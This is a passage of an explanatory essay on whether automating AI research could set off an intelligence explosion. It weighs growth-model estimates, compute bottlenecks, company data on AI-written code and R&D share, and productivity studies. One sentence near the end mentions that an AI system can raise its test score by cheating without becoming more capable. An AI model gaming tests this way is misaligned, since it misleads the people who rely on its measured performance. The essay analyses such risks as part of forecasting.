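If research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency doubles every 12 months and research input doubles every 18, r is 1.5.

In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess, where data are easiest to find. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, they got 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it is weak evidence that progress would fade.

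Newer estimates are higher. In 2025 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1. That year, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and Tom Houlden also took 1.2 as their central value and treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible.

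Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This timetable depends on a λ of 1.40, which is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ should be less than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6 and β is lower in the same proportion, r is still 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration takes 37 months. It takes longer because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while r, their ratio, determines whether progress accelerates at all.

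The estimates of r also come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains with plenty of training compute but much smaller ones with little. Crediting such gains to researchers alone makes r too high for a world where hardware is fixed. This is probably the most serious weakness of the estimates, because the model assumes fixed hardware.

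Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also measure how much compute developers need to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much they need to run one. The central estimates favour acceleration, but by too little to rule out a slowdown.

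### Does research need more compute as well as more ideas?

AI researchers need experiments to test their ideas, and experiments need compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 20 million researchers

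The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. But if a company with 2,000 researchers added 20 million more without adding chips for experiments, each researcher would have about one ten-thousandth of the experimental compute that a researcher has today.

Whether this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for instance because researchers choose and design experiments more carefully, but if σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research output. The table applies the paper's formula to a company where labour and compute start out equally important.

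| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they found a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

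They then assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models, so that research depends on how many of these experiments a company can afford. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-full-scale experiment rose even faster than wages.

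Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Because of this assumption, the second analysis, which controls for training compute, measures only how headcount changes with prices. They warn that its result could be badly wrong. The first analysis also has a problem, because controlling for training compute should not have changed its answer if it had described research correctly.

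Later work has identified more possible bottlenecks but has not settled the value of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the compute used to run experiments, to run AI researchers and to train new models. A shortage of any of these, or of human labour, could weaken the link between better AI and faster research. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to sustain an acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close. A better estimate would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers.

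### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

One way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If a company can predict how a method will perform at full scale from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion can happen. To change that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

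If a model chose experiments well enough to need half as much compute as a human researcher to reach the same findings, it would be worth as much to a company as twice the experimental compute. These gains are limited, because an experimenter who already chooses almost perfectly has little waste left to remove.

Anthropic's TASTE test compared the research judgement of AI models with that of people. Experienced AI safety researchers compared 92 pairs of research proposals, and other researchers agreed with their preferences about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed with the experienced researchers only 60 percent of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48 percent at low effort. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the standard error with 92 pairs is about 5 points. But TASTE measures agreement with human opinions, and people are often wrong about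 which research will succeed. Measuring how much compute models and people need to reach the same result would be more relevant to the compute bottleneck.

### How much of the research do people still do?

People could also become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.56 times as fast. Instant coding would raise that to only 1.67. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better software lets developers run more AI researchers and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The slower of these two processes determines whether growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2026 that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody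 has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

Companies most often report how much code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up its own development. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, and a typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* reports that Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. A July note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggests some reasons. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people can easily use it to write low-value code that nobody would have bothered with before.

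Anthropic's more recent and more informative measure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That is a fast rise, although the remaining 74 percent may include much of the hardest work.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured its own success, and that most of the evidence was about spending. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers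 can complete in hours or days.

Google's automation looks less advanced. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that AI made 91.3 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to the shared code, involved fewer than three exchanges with a person. According to Huxiu, the other 88.1 percent still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts.

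The 88 percent figure shows that most changes still take some human attention, which would become a bottleneck if the number of changes grew a hundredfold. It does not measure the share of the work that people did, because a request with three short corrections counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote. A person may also have stepped in when the AI would have managed alone.

Epoch AI, which is outside the leading AI companies, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the answer to whether AI could do Epoch's jobs as "not yet".

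### Has AI progress become faster?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but that people remain involved. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Argon's model card also reports that the model did not reach Google's warning levels for automating or accelerating AI research.

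Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say something different a few weeks later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), this meant AI systems helping researchers to design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

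Both statements could be true. In the growth model, progress slows unless research effort keeps rising, because improvements get harder to find. AI could therefore do much of the research without speeding up progress. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so one research advance could have produced several releases. Google also had a motive for each statement. An interview is a chance to impress customers and investors, while reporting an acceleration in a safety report might have triggered extra precautions. The October report is the better evidence because it addressed the pace of research directly, but it covered only the first of the four models.

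METR has run experiments to try to measure how AI affects individual programmers. In February, METR (2026) estimated that late-2025 AI tools had cut task times by 18 percent for open-source developers who had taken part in an earlier study, and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR warned that the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment missed developers and tasks for which AI was especially useful. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

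Even if AI makes researchers much faster, overall progress may speed up only modestly, because the amount of compute stays the same. METR's July note cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos sped up the company's research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress vary widely. The METR note puts the figure at about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5 times, and criticises an estimate from Anthropic that implies about 40.

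These guesses can be translated into the growth model. If progress rises with labour to the power of λ while compute stays fixed, then

λ = ln 2 ÷ ln(speed-up needed)

This gives 0.55 for METR's figure, 0.43 for Redwood's and 0.19 for Anthropic's. If β were 0.5, only METR's guess would put r above 1, and Anthropic's would put it below 0.4. The comparison is rough, because making each researcher faster is not quite the same as adding more researchers. But it shows why the dispute over how much AI speeds up researchers matters so much to the argument about an intelligence explosion.

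Researchers can also look for acceleration in the models themselves. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. Then in April 2026 Mythos Preview scored about 161, some 8 points more than Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Growth became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6, so the estimate depends heavily on one or two models.

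The faster rate probably did not last. At that rate, the leading models would have scored about 198 by late October. But Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 at that time, the closest Google had been to the leaders since February. This comparison is approximate because Anthropic may have calculated its scores differently, and companies may have stronger unreleased models.

The length of tasks AI can complete has also been growing faster. It once doubled about every seven months, and Chan and colleagues report that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. But spending on compute also rose steeply over those years, so this doesn't show that AI systems caused the speedup. In January 2026, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop where experts could not agree on whether more automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off.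 Measurements since then show that AI does far more of the work, but not yet that this has produced a lasting acceleration.

### Which of these limits did brains face?

Improvements become harder to find in evolution, much as they do in AI research. In González-Forero's model, brains stopped growing when no remaining genetic variation would increase fertility. AI researchers can likewise use up their best available ideas and have to wait for new ones. Any search that takes the easiest gains first will face this limit. But β depends on how a search works and what it has already found, so we cannot infer its value for AI research from the fossil record.

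A company has to divide its chips among experiments, AI researchers, training runs and customers, much as a body has to divide its energy among its organs. Companies can buy more chips, but new factories and power supplies take time to build, so the limit could still matter during an intelligence explosion that lasted only a few months. Long training runs are like childhood in that they add a delay, in this case to research.

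Natural selection tested variants of the hominin brain, and the size of the population limited how many it could test at once. Hominins did not have to design and test their descendants' brains themselves, so the compute used for AI experiments is more like a population than like a brain. Food, childbirth and wiring made a large brain a burden, whereas a shortage of experiments slows the search for a better AI system, even if that system would be cheap to run.

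Chan and colleagues note that AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming partly because computers can check the answers, while progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for feedback from slow or expensive real-world tests. Natural selection also had slow and noisy feedback, because an animal's total number of offspring was only known at the end of its life. But an AI system can raise its score by cheating on a test without becoming more capable, a problem natural selection did not have because an animal could not raise its fitness by faking the result.

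Human supervision has no biological counterpart, because nobody had to approve a larger brain before it could spread. Companies can reduce this limit by letting AI systems work alone for longer, or keep it on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Huxiu describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a law that would stop companies from using a breakthrough model to develop its successor for 60 to 90 days after training. Like the two-month checks in the earlier example, such a pause would set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement, however high r is.
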